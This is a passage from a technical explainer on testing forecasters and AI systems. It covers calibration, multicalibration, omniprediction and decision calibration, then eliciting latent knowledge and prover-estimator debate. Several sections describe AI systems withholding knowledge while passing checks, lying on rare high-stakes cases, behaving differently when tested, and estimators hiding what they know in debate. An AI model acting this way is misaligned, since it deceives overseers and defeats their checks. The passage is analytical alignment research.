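The second assumption is easier to relax in practice, because examiners usually know something about the process. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) considers processes in which the order of outcomes doesn't matter, like tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. It constructs an exam that uses only the forecasts made and passes a forecaster who gives the true probabilities for any such process, while no strategy guarantees that an ignorant forecaster will pass. Al-Najjar, Sandroni and their co-authors allow a wider range of processes that forecasters can eventually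 learn, and require the forecaster to name a date by which they will have finished learning. After that date the forecaster must make sharp predictions about long-run frequencies, which an ignorant forecaster can't do reliably.

Stewart gives the examiner a prior over processes and allows the exam to fail true experts with a small probability under that prior. Effective exams are then generally possible, though an expert may fail if the true process is one the examiner thought very unlikely. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023), in *Redeeming Falsifiability?*, instead assume an expert who knows only the best current beliefs about the process but can acquire more information. The examiner pays the expert according to how well the resulting theory performs. They argue that such payments can separate experts from non-experts.

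### Forecasters with limited computing power

Sandroni's theorem puts no limit on the forecaster's computing power, and Fortnow and Vohra (2009) show in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* that this matters. For any forecaster with a limited running time, an exam with somewhat more time can simulate the forecaster and construct a sequence in which every outcome had a forecast probability of at most 1/2, so after 20 days the forecaster has given the sequence a probability of less than one in a million. If this sequence occurs, the exam fails anyone who gave it a probability below ε. A truthful forecaster fails this exam with probability less than ε.

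They also construct an exam that runs quickly but is hard for an ignorant forecaster to pass. It reads the outcomes as the digits of a number followed by a proposed list of its prime factors. The forecaster fails if the list is correct and, after seeing the number, the forecaster gave the list's digits a probability below ε. A truthful forecaster fails with probability less than ε. But an ignorant forecaster who passes on every sequence must give the correct factors a probability of at least ε for every number. Anyone could then factor a number by drawing digits from the forecasts about 1/ε times and checking the results. No one knows an efficient way to factor numbers on ordinary computers. In a 2006 version of the paper, an ignorant forecaster must solve PSPACE-hard problems to pass a similar exam.

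The betting algorithm avoids this difficulty because the weights in its tests must be fixed before the outcome arrives. The factoring exam, by contrast, can be graded after the factors appear, by multiplying them. As with counting cliques, checking an answer takes much less computation than predicting it.

Limits remain even when checking rules fix their choices in advance. *On Sequences with Non-Learnable Subsequences* (2008) shows that no single randomised computer program is calibrated on all efficient rules that use both past outcomes and forecasts.

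Chung, Lui and Pass (2013), in *Can theories be tested?*, limit Nature's computing power as well, and this restores the impossibility result. If a polynomial-time algorithm produces the outcomes, an uninformed polynomial-time forecaster can pass any polynomial-time exam that reliably passes informed forecasters. They also prove that good exams exist under some other definitions of a reliable exam and of an uninformed forecaster's success, but not under all of them.

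This seems to conflict with the factoring exam, because a fast program could pick two secret primes and announce their product before the primes themselves. The likely explanation is that Chung and colleagues' Nature has to compute each day's probabilities from the public record, whereas a program with secret primes can easily generate a sequence that is hard to predict from that record. If so, computing limits would help an exam catch an ignorant forecaster only when the process contains something the forecaster can't efficiently work out from the past.

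### Rival forecasters

A second forecaster who does know the truth makes the examiner's task much easier. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, multiply the probabilities that each forecaster gave to what happened and choose the forecaster with the larger product, which gives the same ranking as log loss. Suppose it rains on 70 of 100 days. A forecaster who always said 70% beats one who always said 50% by a factor of about 3,700. An uninformed forecaster can avoid losing only by staying close to the truth on all but a limited number of days, and this limit doesn't depend on the forecaster's strategy.

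Al-Najjar and Weinstein also explain why the impossibility disappears. Suppose a coin toss decides each morning whether the chance of rain will be 10% or 90%. With only one forecaster, 50% is a correct forecast, because the two lotteries combine into a single 50% chance of rain. If a rival knows how the coin landed, the rival's forecasts separate the 10% days from the 90% days, and 50% is badly wrong on both.

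Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, turn this into a calibration check. In their cross-calibration test, they group days by the pair of forecasts made, such as 40% from one forecaster and 30% from the other, and check each forecaster's calibration within each group. If the disagreement recurs indefinitely, at least one forecaster fails, just as two models that disagree about many people can't both pass. An informed forecaster passes no matter what the others do. When an informed forecaster is also being tested, any strategy of an uninformed one fails for all but a topologically small set of true processes. Unlike Al-Najjar and Weinstein, Feinberg and Stewart give no uniform limit on how long this takes, and a topologically small set can still have a high probability.

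These results are weaker if nobody is informed. Under Al-Najjar and Weinstein's comparison, an ignorant forecaster still wins. Feinberg and Stewart show that under a stricter version of their test, two ignorant forecasters can both pass only on a topologically small set of sequences. One of them may still pass, however, and the stricter version also fails some informed forecasters. Their result also assumes that the forecasters can't coordinate their random choices. Two copies of one program with the same random seed would always agree, so the test would be no stronger than checking one of them alone.

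## Does passing the tests amount to honesty?

Passing the tests makes a system's predictions useful, but it guarantees that they are honest only if the checker can at least roughly compute what the system believes. A listener who acts on predictions that pass does nearly as well as they would with any other policy the tests cover, whatever the system believes. But if the system knows more than the checker can test for, it can withhold that knowledge and still pass.

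### Acting on a calibrated forecast

To trust a forecast, in the sense used by *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024), is to choose the action that would be best if outcomes occurred with the stated probabilities. Suppose a listener gets a payoff between 0 and 1 that depends on their action and the outcome. Let b be the policy of trusting the forecast, and let π be any other policy that picks an action from the forecast alone. If the expected calibration error (ECE) is at most ε, then

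real payoff of b ≥ simulated payoff of b − ε

simulated payoff of b ≥ simulated payoff of π

simulated payoff of π ≥ real payoff of π − ε

The middle line holds because the forecasts are the true probabilities in the simulation, so no policy based on them beats b. For the other two lines, replacing the real outcomes with simulated ones in the cases with forecast v changes the share of yeses from E[y | p = v] to v, and the average payoff changes by no more than that share does. Averaged over all forecasts, the payoff changes by at most the ECE. Trusting the forecast therefore gives an average payoff at most 2ε below that of π. Collina and colleagues prove the bound this way.

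A listener who trusts the forecasts can lose close to 2ε. Suppose a forecaster says 49% every day, it rains on 59% of days, and the listener scores 1 for each correct guess about whether it will rain. A trusting listener always guesses "dry" and is right 41% of the time, while always guessing "rain" would be right 59% of the time. The ECE is 0.10, and the listener loses 0.18 per day on average.

When forecasts are perfectly calibrated, a listener who has only the forecasts loses nothing by trusting them, which Gopalan and colleagues call "no regrets" in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*. The listener's average loss also equals the loss they would have calculated from the forecasts in advance, which the paper calls "no surprises".

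### Listeners with other goals and information

Omniprediction extends the comparison to rules that use more than the forecast, such as those of a doctor who has also examined the patient. *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) defines an omnipredictor for a set of losses and a class of rules that map cases to actions. For every loss in the set, each prediction can be converted into an action that does nearly as well, on average, as the best rule in the class for that loss. The conversion may depend on the loss but needs no further data.

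A rule trained for one loss usually can't be converted in this way. Suppose a patient has two measurements, x₁ and x₂, and the probability of illness is x₁/(x₁ + x₂). If a missed illness is as bad as a needless treatment, the doctor should treat when x₁ is larger than x₂. If it is nine times as bad, the doctor should treat when the probability is above 10%, that is, when x₁ is larger than x₂/9. The doctor can apply either rule using the probability, but can't work out the second rule from the first rule's yes-or-no answers.

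The main theorem of *Omnipredictors* is that a predictor that is multicalibrated on a class of rules is an omnipredictor for that class, for losses that change gradually with the action and are convex in it (the loss at the midpoint of two actions is never more than the average of their losses). Multicalibration here means that, among cases with the same prediction, a rule's actions have almost no correlation with the outcomes. To see why this is enough, take all the patients with prediction v, and suppose a rival rule assigns each of them a dose.

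1. Replace the doses of the patients who turn out to be ill with their average, and do the same for those who turn out to be healthy. Because the loss is convex, this can't make the rival's expected loss any higher.
2. By multicalibration, the two averages are nearly equal, so replacing both with a single dose changes the loss only slightly.
3. The best single dose for a set in which a fraction v are ill is the dose that a listener who trusts the prediction would choose.

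The rival therefore has almost no advantage over the trusting listener at any predicted value. The result extends to weighted sums of a few rules in the class, but it can fail for non-convex losses and for rules that apply a cut-off to the output of another rule.

Dwork and colleagues give a shorter proof in *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back*. It uses the same three lines as the proof for calibrated forecasts, except that the rival may now look at the whole case. Calibration still ensures that the trusting listener's real and simulated losses are nearly equal. Multiaccuracy does the same for the rival's losses, as long as the collection of groups includes, for each action, the set of cases in which the rival takes it.

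The assistant that judged equal numbers of medical claims (S) and legal claims (T) shows what this shorter route does and doesn't guarantee. It is calibrated overall and multiaccurate on S and T, even though the medical claims it rates 0.4 are true more often than those it rates 0.6. A listener who bets on each claim according to its prediction wins 60% of the time, while one who uses only the kind of claim wins 50%. But a listener who uses both can win 70% by betting against the assistant on medical claims and with it on legal ones. If the assistant were multicalibrated on S and T, no rule based on the prediction and the kind of claim could do better than following its predictions.

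### Listeners with few options

When there are many possible outcomes, full calibration takes far more data than most listeners' decisions require. A model that gives distributions over ten skin diseases in steps of 10 percentage points can make 92,378 different predictions, but a hospital with three treatments only needs to know which one to choose. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) therefore proposes decision calibration, which requires that real and simulated outcomes give the same average loss for every loss and decision rule in a chosen set.

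For the hospital, it is enough if the model's average prediction for each disease is right among the patients for whom its predictions favour each treatment. With three treatments and ten diseases, that makes 30 averages. Among the patients for whom the predictions favour antibiotics, for example, the predicted average benefit of every treatment is then correct. Antibiotics have the highest predicted benefit for each of these patients, so antibiotics are the best single treatment for the group. Collina and colleagues describe this as having no swap regret, since the hospital can't gain by replacing one treatment with another wherever it occurs.

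The hospital can also calculate its average loss before it sees any outcomes. Zhao and colleagues consider this important because hospitals often can't follow up all their patients. They give an algorithm that works for all decision makers who choose among at most K actions, and the amount of data it requires grows only polynomially in K and the number of outcomes. In experiments with skin-lesion images and ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it led to better decisions and more accurate loss estimates than existing recalibration methods. The guarantee covers only decision rules that use the prediction alone. Collina and colleagues extend the idea to rules that also use information about the case, by adding tests for those rules.

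### From report to belief

None of these guarantees mentions what the system believes, but one further test does. Let q(x) be the system's belief about case x, and p(x) its report. Expanding the squares gives

E[(p − y)²] = E[(q − y)²] − E[(q − p)²] + 2 E[(q − p)(y − p)]

The last expectation is the bias of a test that gives each case the weight q(x) − p(x). Collina and colleagues use a test of this form to make a predictor at least as accurate as some rival model. If the rival is the system's own belief, the same equation limits dishonesty. Suppose that the belief is at least as accurate as the report, so that E[(q − y)²] ≤ E[(p − y)²], and that the test has a bias of at most ε. Then

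E[(q − p)²] ≤ 2ε

The root-mean-square gap between report and belief is at most 10 percentage points when ε = 0.005, and at most 32 points when ε = 0.05. A stronger result holds if the belief is right on average both in the cases where it is above the report and in the cases where it is below. A test that gives the first group weight 1 and the second weight −1 then has a bias equal to the average absolute gap, so passing this test limits that gap to ε.

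It is enough for the test class to contain q − p, or q′ − p for some function q′ close to q. The checker doesn't have to find the belief inside the system or know which test matches it. If q′ differs from q by η on average, the limit becomes 2(ε + η). Reports that are far from an accurate belief the checker could approximate will therefore fail some test in the class.

If "belief" means the best estimate the system can compute, the condition that the belief is at least as accurate as the report holds almost automatically, because the system can compute its own report. Evans and colleagues suggest instead identifying a system's beliefs with whatever predicts its competent behaviour and corresponds to the computations that cause that behaviour. A belief in this sense may be less accurate than the report. If its expected squared error exceeds the report's by δ, the limit on E[(q − p)²] rises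 to 2ε + δ.

Suppose the exaggerator, which said 100% for claims that were true 90% of the time and 40% for claims that were true 50% of the time, believes those numbers and acts on them. Its honest reports fail the calibration test. If training changes its reports to 90% and 50% but not its beliefs, it passes. Each report is then dishonest, because it differs from the system's belief by 10 points, but it is more useful to a listener. A system can therefore be honest and pass the tests only if its beliefs are reasonably accurate.

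### Withholding what the checker cannot test

In the two-group example, the cell-by-cell repair ended with the correct values of 0.2 and 0.8 for the legal claims. It ended with 0.5 for every medical claim in S, although half of those claims are true 60% of the time and the other half 40%. A system that makes the same reports passes the same tests, even if it can tell the two halves of S apart, perhaps after a long computation.

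The missing test is q − p, which is 0.1 for one half of S, −0.1 for the other half and 0 for the legal claims. The true rates differ from the reports by the same amounts, so the test's bias is ½ · 0.1² = 0.005. With weights of 1 and −1 instead of 0.1 and −0.1, the bias is 0.05. About 450 claims with known outcomes would be enough to detect this bias reliably if the checker could sort the medical claims into the two halves, but it has no way to do so. A listener who bets on every claim wins 65% of the time instead of the 70% that the system's knowledge would allow.

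This is close to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is to train a system to report what it knows even where people can't check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner that uses the model to choose actions whose predicted results look good. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that the footage looks fine whatever is happening. The model may have predicted the tampering, but a person who sees only the footage can't detect it.

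The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* illustrates this with a pair of worlds. In one, a diamond is safe, and in the other, someone has stolen it and hacked the camera to show it still in place. A "direct translator" answers from the model's knowledge of the diamond, whereas a "human simulator" answers as a person watching the footage would. The footage is identical, so the human simulator gives the same answer in both worlds.

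Suppose 1,000 videos all appear to show the diamond in place, and human viewers always conclude that it is safe, but in 50 cases it is actually missing. The table compares three ways of reporting the chance that the diamond is safe. The tests can use only the footage, the report and the recorded outcome, and their tolerance is 0.01.

| Reporter | Report when safe | Report when stolen | Passes with true outcomes? | Passes with human verdicts as outcomes? |
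| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct translator | 100% | 0% | Yes | No |
| Base-rate reporter | 95% | 95% | Yes | No |
| Human simulator | 100% | 100% | No | Yes |

If the checker later learns what happened to the diamonds, the human simulator fails the tests. But the tests can't distinguish the direct translator from a reporter that could identify the missing diamonds but reports only the average rate at which diamonds go missing. If the checker has only human verdicts, the human simulator passes and the other two reporters fail. Better tests can help detect a reporter that withholds information, but rejecting the human simulator requires data on what happened to the diamonds.

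### Predicting the predictor's own loss

One way to look for withheld knowledge is to ask whether anyone can predict when the system will be wrong. A system that reports p expects a squared error of p(1 − p), if its report is its real estimate. Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, use this as a baseline and train a second model, a loss predictor, to estimate the error on each case more accurately. They prove that beating the baseline is equivalent to finding a test that the original predictor fails. For squared error, the reason is the identity

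(y − p)² − p(1 − p) = (1 − 2p)(y − p)

The left side is the baseline's error. If a loss predictor L can predict part of it, the weight (L − p(1 − p))(1 − 2p) must correlate with y − p, so this weight is a test with a bias. L's advantage is the amount by which it reduces the mean squared error of the loss estimates. An advantage of α yields a test with a bias of at least α/2. Conversely, a test of this form with a bias of β yields a loss predictor with an advantage of at least β².

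A loss predictor that receives only the prediction can find failures of calibration, and one that also receives the case can find failures of multicalibration. Gollakota and colleagues add a third kind, which also receives a representation of the case, such as the values in the last layers of the neural network that made the prediction. In principle, a checker much more powerful than the network could recompute these values from the case. For a weaker checker, reading them may be the only practical way to run the test. Some networks already have a second output, trained on these values, that predicts the loss of the first. By the theorem, if that second output clearly beats the baseline, the network's predictions leave out information contained in its internal values.

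This seems well suited to the system whose reports omit information it has about S, but squared error can't reveal the omission because the system reports p = 0.5 there. At that report, the squared error is 0.25 whether the outcome is yes or no, so a loss predictor has no variation to predict. Log loss has the same problem. Gollakota and colleagues suggest using several proper losses that have this problem at different values of p. For example, one could add a fixed penalty of 0.5 to the squared error whenever the outcome is yes. The penalty doesn't depend on the report, so the loss is still proper. The system's reports now imply an average loss of 0.50 throughout S, but the real averages are 0.55 in one half and 0.45 in the other. A loss predictor that can separate the halves using the system's internal values will beat the baseline.

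Gollakota and colleagues tested the link between loss prediction and multicalibration on two public datasets, one on credit default with 13 subgroups and one on bank marketing with 15. They trained several kinds of base predictor and four kinds of loss predictor that received the case and the prediction. The larger the base predictor's worst calibration error in any subgroup, the more the loss predictors improved on the baseline. The loss predictors barely improved on it when the base predictor was already well calibrated, as with logistic regression and random forests. None of them read the base predictors' internal values, so the experiments support the equivalence but don't show that the method can uncover withheld knowledge.

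A loss predictor's success wouldn't by itself show that the network was dishonest, because the predictor might work out the difference between the two halves from raw details that the network had merely passed along. The network's report would still be worse than it could have been.

### Errors where they do most harm

Every limit so far applies to an average over cases. With ε = 0.01, a system that is certain of every answer and always right could state the opposite of its belief in 1% of cases and still pass. Over 100,000 questions a year, that is 1,000 false reports, and they might fall on the questions where they do the most damage. AISI's *Learning Theory*, part of its research agenda, raises the same difficulty for training methods that guarantee honesty in all but a fraction ε of cases. Its open problems include how to restrict what a system can do in those cases and how to use such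 systems where a single error could cause large-scale harm.

The best reply is to give important cases their own tests. If one question in 1,000 is high-stakes, lying about all of them shifts the average bias over all questions by at most 0.001. But with about 200 high-stakes questions whose outcomes are known, the checker can measure the average error on such questions to within 10 percentage points. It should collect these questions deliberately, since a random sample would need about 200,000 questions to include that many. The same approach works for any pattern of lying that the checker can recognise, such as a bias on questions about the developer's own products.

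This doesn't help when the dangerous cases look like all the others, or when the first error is catastrophic. AISI suggests studying systems that are allowed to decline unsafe or uncertain questions, though the overseer then learns less about those questions.

### Cases unlike those in the tests

The guarantees also depend on how often each kind of case occurs. Suppose a hospital's predictor passes when 20% of the patients are elderly, and the share then rises to 60%. A bias of 0.01 that came entirely from elderly patients becomes 0.03, because there are now three times as many of them. More generally, let r(x) be the factor by which case x becomes more common. A test with weight w has the same bias on the new cases as a test with weight r·w had on the old ones:

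E_new[w(x)(y − p(x))] = E_old[r(x) w(x)(y − p(x))]

If r never exceeds R and the class contains the test with weight r·w/R, the new bias is at most Rε. Passing a rich class of tests therefore protects a predictor against many changes in the mix of cases, including some that nobody foresaw. Gopalan and Hu list adapting predictors to new populations among the main applications of multicalibration.

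The argument assumes that each case has the same chance of a yes as before and that the new cases are at least somewhat like the old ones. A new disease violates both assumptions. Algorithms that make predictions in sequence can adapt to such changes, but only after outcomes arrive. Their guarantees are also about long-run averages.

A system that detects when it is being tested poses a harder problem, because its reports may change even if the cases don't. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves that finite behavioural tests can't distinguish an aligned system from one that behaves the same way under test but differently elsewhere. A checker can reduce the risk by secretly drawing test cases from real use, so that the system has no sign it is being tested. The guarantee then applies to the system's real work, though still only on average.

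### When the outcomes are human verdicts

The tests compare predictions with whatever the checker records as the outcome. If people accept 80% of the claims in some group but only 50% of the group's claims are true, a predictor trained on their verdicts must predict 80% on average to pass. An honest system that predicts 50% would fail. The error doesn't shrink with more data or stronger tests, because these only make the predictor match the verdicts more closely.

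Reliable outcomes that are hard to obtain can help even when there are few of them. A few thousand cases are enough to check tens of millions of tests to within 0.05, so an overseer could investigate a random sample thoroughly and use verdicts that are easier to obtain for everything else. The system must not be able to guess which cases are in the sample, or it could be honest only about those cases. The overseer also has to follow every sampled case to the end. If a hospital loses touch with its sickest patients, for example, the outcomes it records will be too favourable.

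For many claims, there will never be a practical way to obtain a reliable outcome. Debate between AI systems is one attempt to make human verdicts on such claims more accurate. If the tests use those verdicts as outcomes, passing them shows honesty only to the extent that the debates lead to correct verdicts.

A system with perfect outcomes can still choose which true facts to mention and how to frame them. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) points out that these choices can influence a judge even when the judge reaches the correct verdict.

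### Negligence, delusion and silence

Passing the tests is closer to the truthfulness standard of Evans and colleagues than to their definition of honesty. They propose that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that were unacceptably likely to be false when an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. Whether a falsehood is negligent depends on the information the system had, what contemporary AI can understand and the standards of the field, but not on why the system said it. Outcome indistinguishability doesn't depend on motives either. It depends on the information in the case and on the test class, which defines the errors a predictor should have avoided.

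Testing reports against outcomes rather than beliefs helps with strategic delusion, in which a system satisfies a standard of honesty by coming to believe a convenient falsehood. Consider two systems that both say 0.5 for every medical claim. One can tell the two halves of S apart, while the other has learned never to look at the details that separate them. Only the first is dishonest, but their reports are identical, so they pass or fail the same tests. If the checker finds a way to sort the claims, both fail, so the second system gains nothing by deceiving itself.

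The standard also applies to systems made of many parts. Evans and colleagues compare these to a company whose spokesperson sincerely repeats something other employees know to be false. It may be hard to say who lied, or whether anyone did, but a checker can still test the numbers the whole system gives its users.

The standards differ most on withholding information. Evans and colleagues' narrow standard almost never requires a system to reveal anything, and always allows silence. A system that declined to judge medical claims would comply. Their broader ideal also asks a system to be well calibrated, informative and open about the limits of its knowledge. A system that gives a probability of 0.5 when it could give 0.4 or 0.6 is perfectly calibrated on those claims, but it is neither informative nor open. This is worse than silence, because a listener will take 0.5 to mean that the system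 has no evidence either way.

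## How is indistinguishability used in AI debate?

In AI debate, two systems argue about a question in front of a human judge who couldn't answer it alone. A debater may know that an argument is wrong but be unable to find the mistake. Prover-estimator debate lets this debater state probabilities instead of pointing to the mistake. The debater's opponent must not be able to distinguish these probabilities from the correct answers.

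### Recursive debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train AI systems on questions that people can't judge directly. In its recursive form, one debater supports an answer with several subclaims and the other disputes one of them. The debate then continues on the disputed subclaim until the disagreement is small enough for the judge to settle.

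*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a large change to a program. The challenger says that one function returns a wrong value for a certain input. The code's author traces the function step by step, the challenger disputes a step that calls a library, and the code's author cites the library's documentation. The challenger replies that the production system runs a different version of the library. The judge can check which version it runs without understanding the rest of the code.

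If each claim in an argument splits into ten subclaims, six levels of splitting produce a million simple claims, and the judge reads only one. This works if the challenger always knows which subclaim is false. Debaters with unlimited computing power do know, and Irving and his co-authors proved that with such debaters a polynomial-time judge could decide every problem in PSPACE. Real debaters have limited computing power, so they may not always know which subclaim is false.

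### Flaws that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tested debate on physics problems with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, which they call the obfuscated arguments problem.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime without revealing its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that the number is prime. It divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root of RSA-2048 into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Both debaters know that exactly one of these ten claims is false. But to say which one, the honest debater would have to know roughly where the smaller factor lies, and answering the same question about smaller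 and smaller ranges would amount to factoring the number. If it guesses, it has a one-in-ten chance of choosing the false claim in each round, so its chance of guessing correctly six times in a row is one in a million. The dishonest debater can make this argument without knowing where the factor is.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments that list places where a factor might be. They found no such warning sign in the physics problems. Their general recipe is to support the false answer with a relevant subclaim that has about a 50% chance of being true, argue that the subclaim implies the answer, and repeat. In formal logic, one can split any claim C into "C or B" and "C or not B", where B is a statement whose truth nobody in the debate can determine. Both parts are true if C is true, but exactly one is false if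 C is false, and finding it requires knowing whether B is true. After ten rounds of splitting every part, a false claim rests on 1,024 statements, of which 1,023 are true.

Honest arguments can look much like obfuscated ones. In the physics debates, two honest arguments each had about 30 claims when less than half written out, and the judge often needed at least 99% confidence in a single claim to side with the honest debater. A dishonest opponent can say that an honest argument must contain a mistake it can't find, which is what an honest opponent says about an obfuscated argument. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust only arguments in which a random search would find the flaws. Such arguments are either fairly short or robust enough to survive a few mistakes.

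In 2024, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras avoided the problem by requiring debaters to write out the whole argument in a form a person could check. But this gives up the main advantage of recursion, which is that nobody has to produce most of the argument.

### How prover-estimator debate works

In the new protocol, the prover answers the question and splits claims into subclaims, while the estimator only assigns probabilities. The prover, rather than the estimator, then chooses which subclaim to pursue, so the prover has to find a mistake in the estimator's probabilities.

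The debate opens with the prover answering yes or no. The estimator states a probability that the correct answer is yes, and a trusted random draw turns this probability into a simulated answer. If the simulated answer matches the prover's, the prover earns a small bonus. Each round then has five steps.

1. The prover bets on the estimator's probability p for the current claim. The bet is +1 if it thinks p is too low, −1 if it thinks p is too high and 0 if it thinks p is about right.
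2. The prover splits the claim into q subclaims. A fixed rule determines whether the claim holds, given the answers to the subclaims.
3. The estimator assigns a probability to each of the 2^q possible combinations of answers.
4. A trusted random draw selects one combination, and the rule gives a result of 1 if the claim holds and 0 if it doesn't. The prover earns stake × bet × (result − p).
5. The prover picks one subclaim. It becomes the current claim, and p becomes the probability that the estimator's distribution gives it.

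The estimator and the prover play a zero-sum game. In the last round, a human verdict replaces the simulated result. The human sees evidence from a copy of the prover that has no access to the rest of the debate, so the prover can't adapt its evidence to how the debate went.

Until the last round, the rewards depend only on whether the estimator's probabilities are consistent with each other. The stakes grow by a factor ρ each round to stop the estimator from explaining away a large error through a series of smaller ones. Suppose every claim rests on ten pieces of evidence and holds if at least six of them do. All the evidence is sound, so the correct answer is yes, and the debate has two rounds of splitting before the human verdict. The estimator wrongly gives this answer a probability of 20%. To stay consistent, it can say there is an 80% chance that exactly five of the ten pieces fail.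 Each piece then has a 60% chance of holding, so the error has halved from 80 points to 40. With stakes that double each round (ρ = 2), the prover expects the following rewards.

| Stage | Stake | Probability at issue if the estimator keeps lying | Reward in that case | Reward if the estimator turns truthful after the opening |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opening bonus | 1/8 | 20% | 0.025 | 0.025 |
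| First split | 1/4 | 20% | 0 | 0.2 |
| Second split | 1/2 | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| Human verdict | 1 | 80% | 0.2 | 0 |
| Total | | | 0.225 | 0.225 |

A truthful estimator would have given up only the opening bonus of 0.125. Lying reduces the estimator's loss by 0.1 in the opening but adds 0.2 later. The added loss is the same no matter when the error is exposed, because the stakes grow as fast as the error can shrink.

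### One false subclaim among q

Suppose the prover claims that RSA-2048 is prime and splits the possible factors into q ranges, chosen so that neither player can tell which is more likely to contain the factor. Each subclaim is that one of the ranges contains no factor. The estimator gives the main claim a probability of 0%. It treats exactly one of the q subclaims as false and gives each a 1/q chance of being that one. These probabilities are consistent with each other, and the estimator didn't need to factor anything to assign them.

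The prover can pick a range and bet that the estimator's probability is too low. With ten ranges, the estimator gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. If a judge could check the chosen subclaim immediately at a stake of 1, the prover would gain 0.1 nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 the rest of the time:

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

The opposite bet also has an expected value of zero. If the prover splits its chosen range into ten again, each smaller range has a 1/100 chance of containing the factor. A bet against one of these would usually win 0.01 and occasionally lose 0.99. The prover can profit only by finding ranges that contain the factor more or less often than the estimator predicts, and we assume it can't do this.

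The estimator's errors go undetected for the same reason as those of the predictor that gives 1/2 to every member of a population in which each answer is either certainly yes or certainly no. The prover's expected reward is the average of its bet times the error in p, so the bet acts as the weight in a test. Training a prover to win therefore trains it to find tests that the estimator fails.

### How large the estimator has to be

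Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a result for any prover with a fixed strategy. They use a version of outcome indistinguishability in which tests give scores between −1 and 1 instead of accepting or rejecting. Let Z be the set of possible combinations of answers, so |Z| = 2^q. For any set of tests and any tolerance δ, some function assigns probabilities to these combinations so that each test's average score differs by less than δ between the correct answers and simulated answers drawn from those probabilities. A circuit with about |Z|²/δ² gates can compute this function if each gate may call one of the tests.

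The proof adapts the update algorithm for multicalibration. It starts with equal probabilities for all combinations and corrects them by online gradient descent, a standard method that needs about |Z|/δ² corrections here. Each correction evaluates the test on all |Z| combinations, for a total of about |Z|²/δ² evaluations.

For ten subclaims and δ = 0.1, |Z| is 1,024 and the circuit needs about 10⁸ gates. With 20 subclaims, it needs about 10¹⁴, so the number of subclaims per round has to stay small. The bound doesn't depend on how hard the subclaims are or on how many strategies the prover could have used. The bound for the earlier algorithm in *Beyond Bernoulli* grows only in proportion to |Z|, but it has an extra factor about as large as the number of weights in the prover's neural network.

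The estimator needs such a function in every round. The full construction has about q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η² gates, where n is the question's length in bits, d is the number of rounds of splitting and η is the total reward the prover can gain by spotting errors.

### Completeness, soundness and equilibrium

Completeness means that an honest prover can secure a good payoff, and soundness means that a dishonest one can't. The protocol has both properties, with conditions on the first:

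honest prover's expected payoff ≥ 1/ρ^(d+1)

any prover's expected payoff < Pr[its answer is correct]/ρ^(d+1) + η

The first line holds against every estimator, however powerful, on questions where the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and has a stable argument. An argument is stable if small errors about the subclaims can't add up to a large error about the claim they support. The honest prover bets in the right direction each time and continues with the subclaim on which the estimator is furthest from the truth.

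The second line requires neither condition. The estimator ensures that betting on its errors earns almost nothing, so the prover can earn little beyond the opening bonus. The prover can't tell the estimator's simulated answers from correct ones, so it wins the bonus about as often as its own answers are correct. With ρ = 2 and three rounds of splitting, an honest prover earns at least 0.0625 per debate, while a prover that is right 80% of the time earns at most about 0.05.

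Comparing the two lines shows that the prover does best by answering correctly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues express this as a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. If the prover commits first, it answers more than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly in every approximate equilibrium (more than 95% when ε = 0.01). The 5ε consists of 2ε for questions where the prover lacks a suitable argument, ε for what it can still gain from the estimator's errors, and 2ε because the players are only approximately at equilibrium. The original 2025 version of the paper gave 1 − 4ε, but its main theorem defined stability incorrectly. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and corrected the error.

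The prover has to commit to a strategy first because the proof builds the estimator from that strategy. If the prover changes its strategy, it may run tests that the old estimator fails. In training, this means updating the estimator several times for every update to the prover, so that the estimator stays adapted to the prover's current strategy.

### Who is honest with whom

The estimator's probabilities only have to withstand this prover. They needn't match the estimator's beliefs, and another prover might easily beat them. Suppose the estimator has secretly factored RSA-2048. It can still give each of ten ranges a 10% chance of containing the factor without losing anything on average, because the prover can't find the right range. A reader of the debate therefore can't assume that the probabilities reflect everything the estimator knows.

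The theorem implies that the prover's answer to the main question is usually correct. Completeness assumes that the prover can solve every subclaim, so the prover is also in a position to believe a correct answer. This assumption makes truth and honesty coincide. If the prover knows the answer only through intuitions that it can't turn into a suitable argument, the theorem gives no reason to expect an honest answer.

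The guarantee also depends on what the estimator knows about the prover. A commenter on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a forum post introducing the protocol (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), asked what happens if the prover knows where a flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving replied that they are supposed to be the same model or similar ones, with access to the same methods. In the proof, the estimator can call the prover's strategy at every gate. For practical use, Irving suggested letting the estimator read the prover's thoughts or context, and accepted that a much stronger prover could find arguments that the estimator couldn't defend against.

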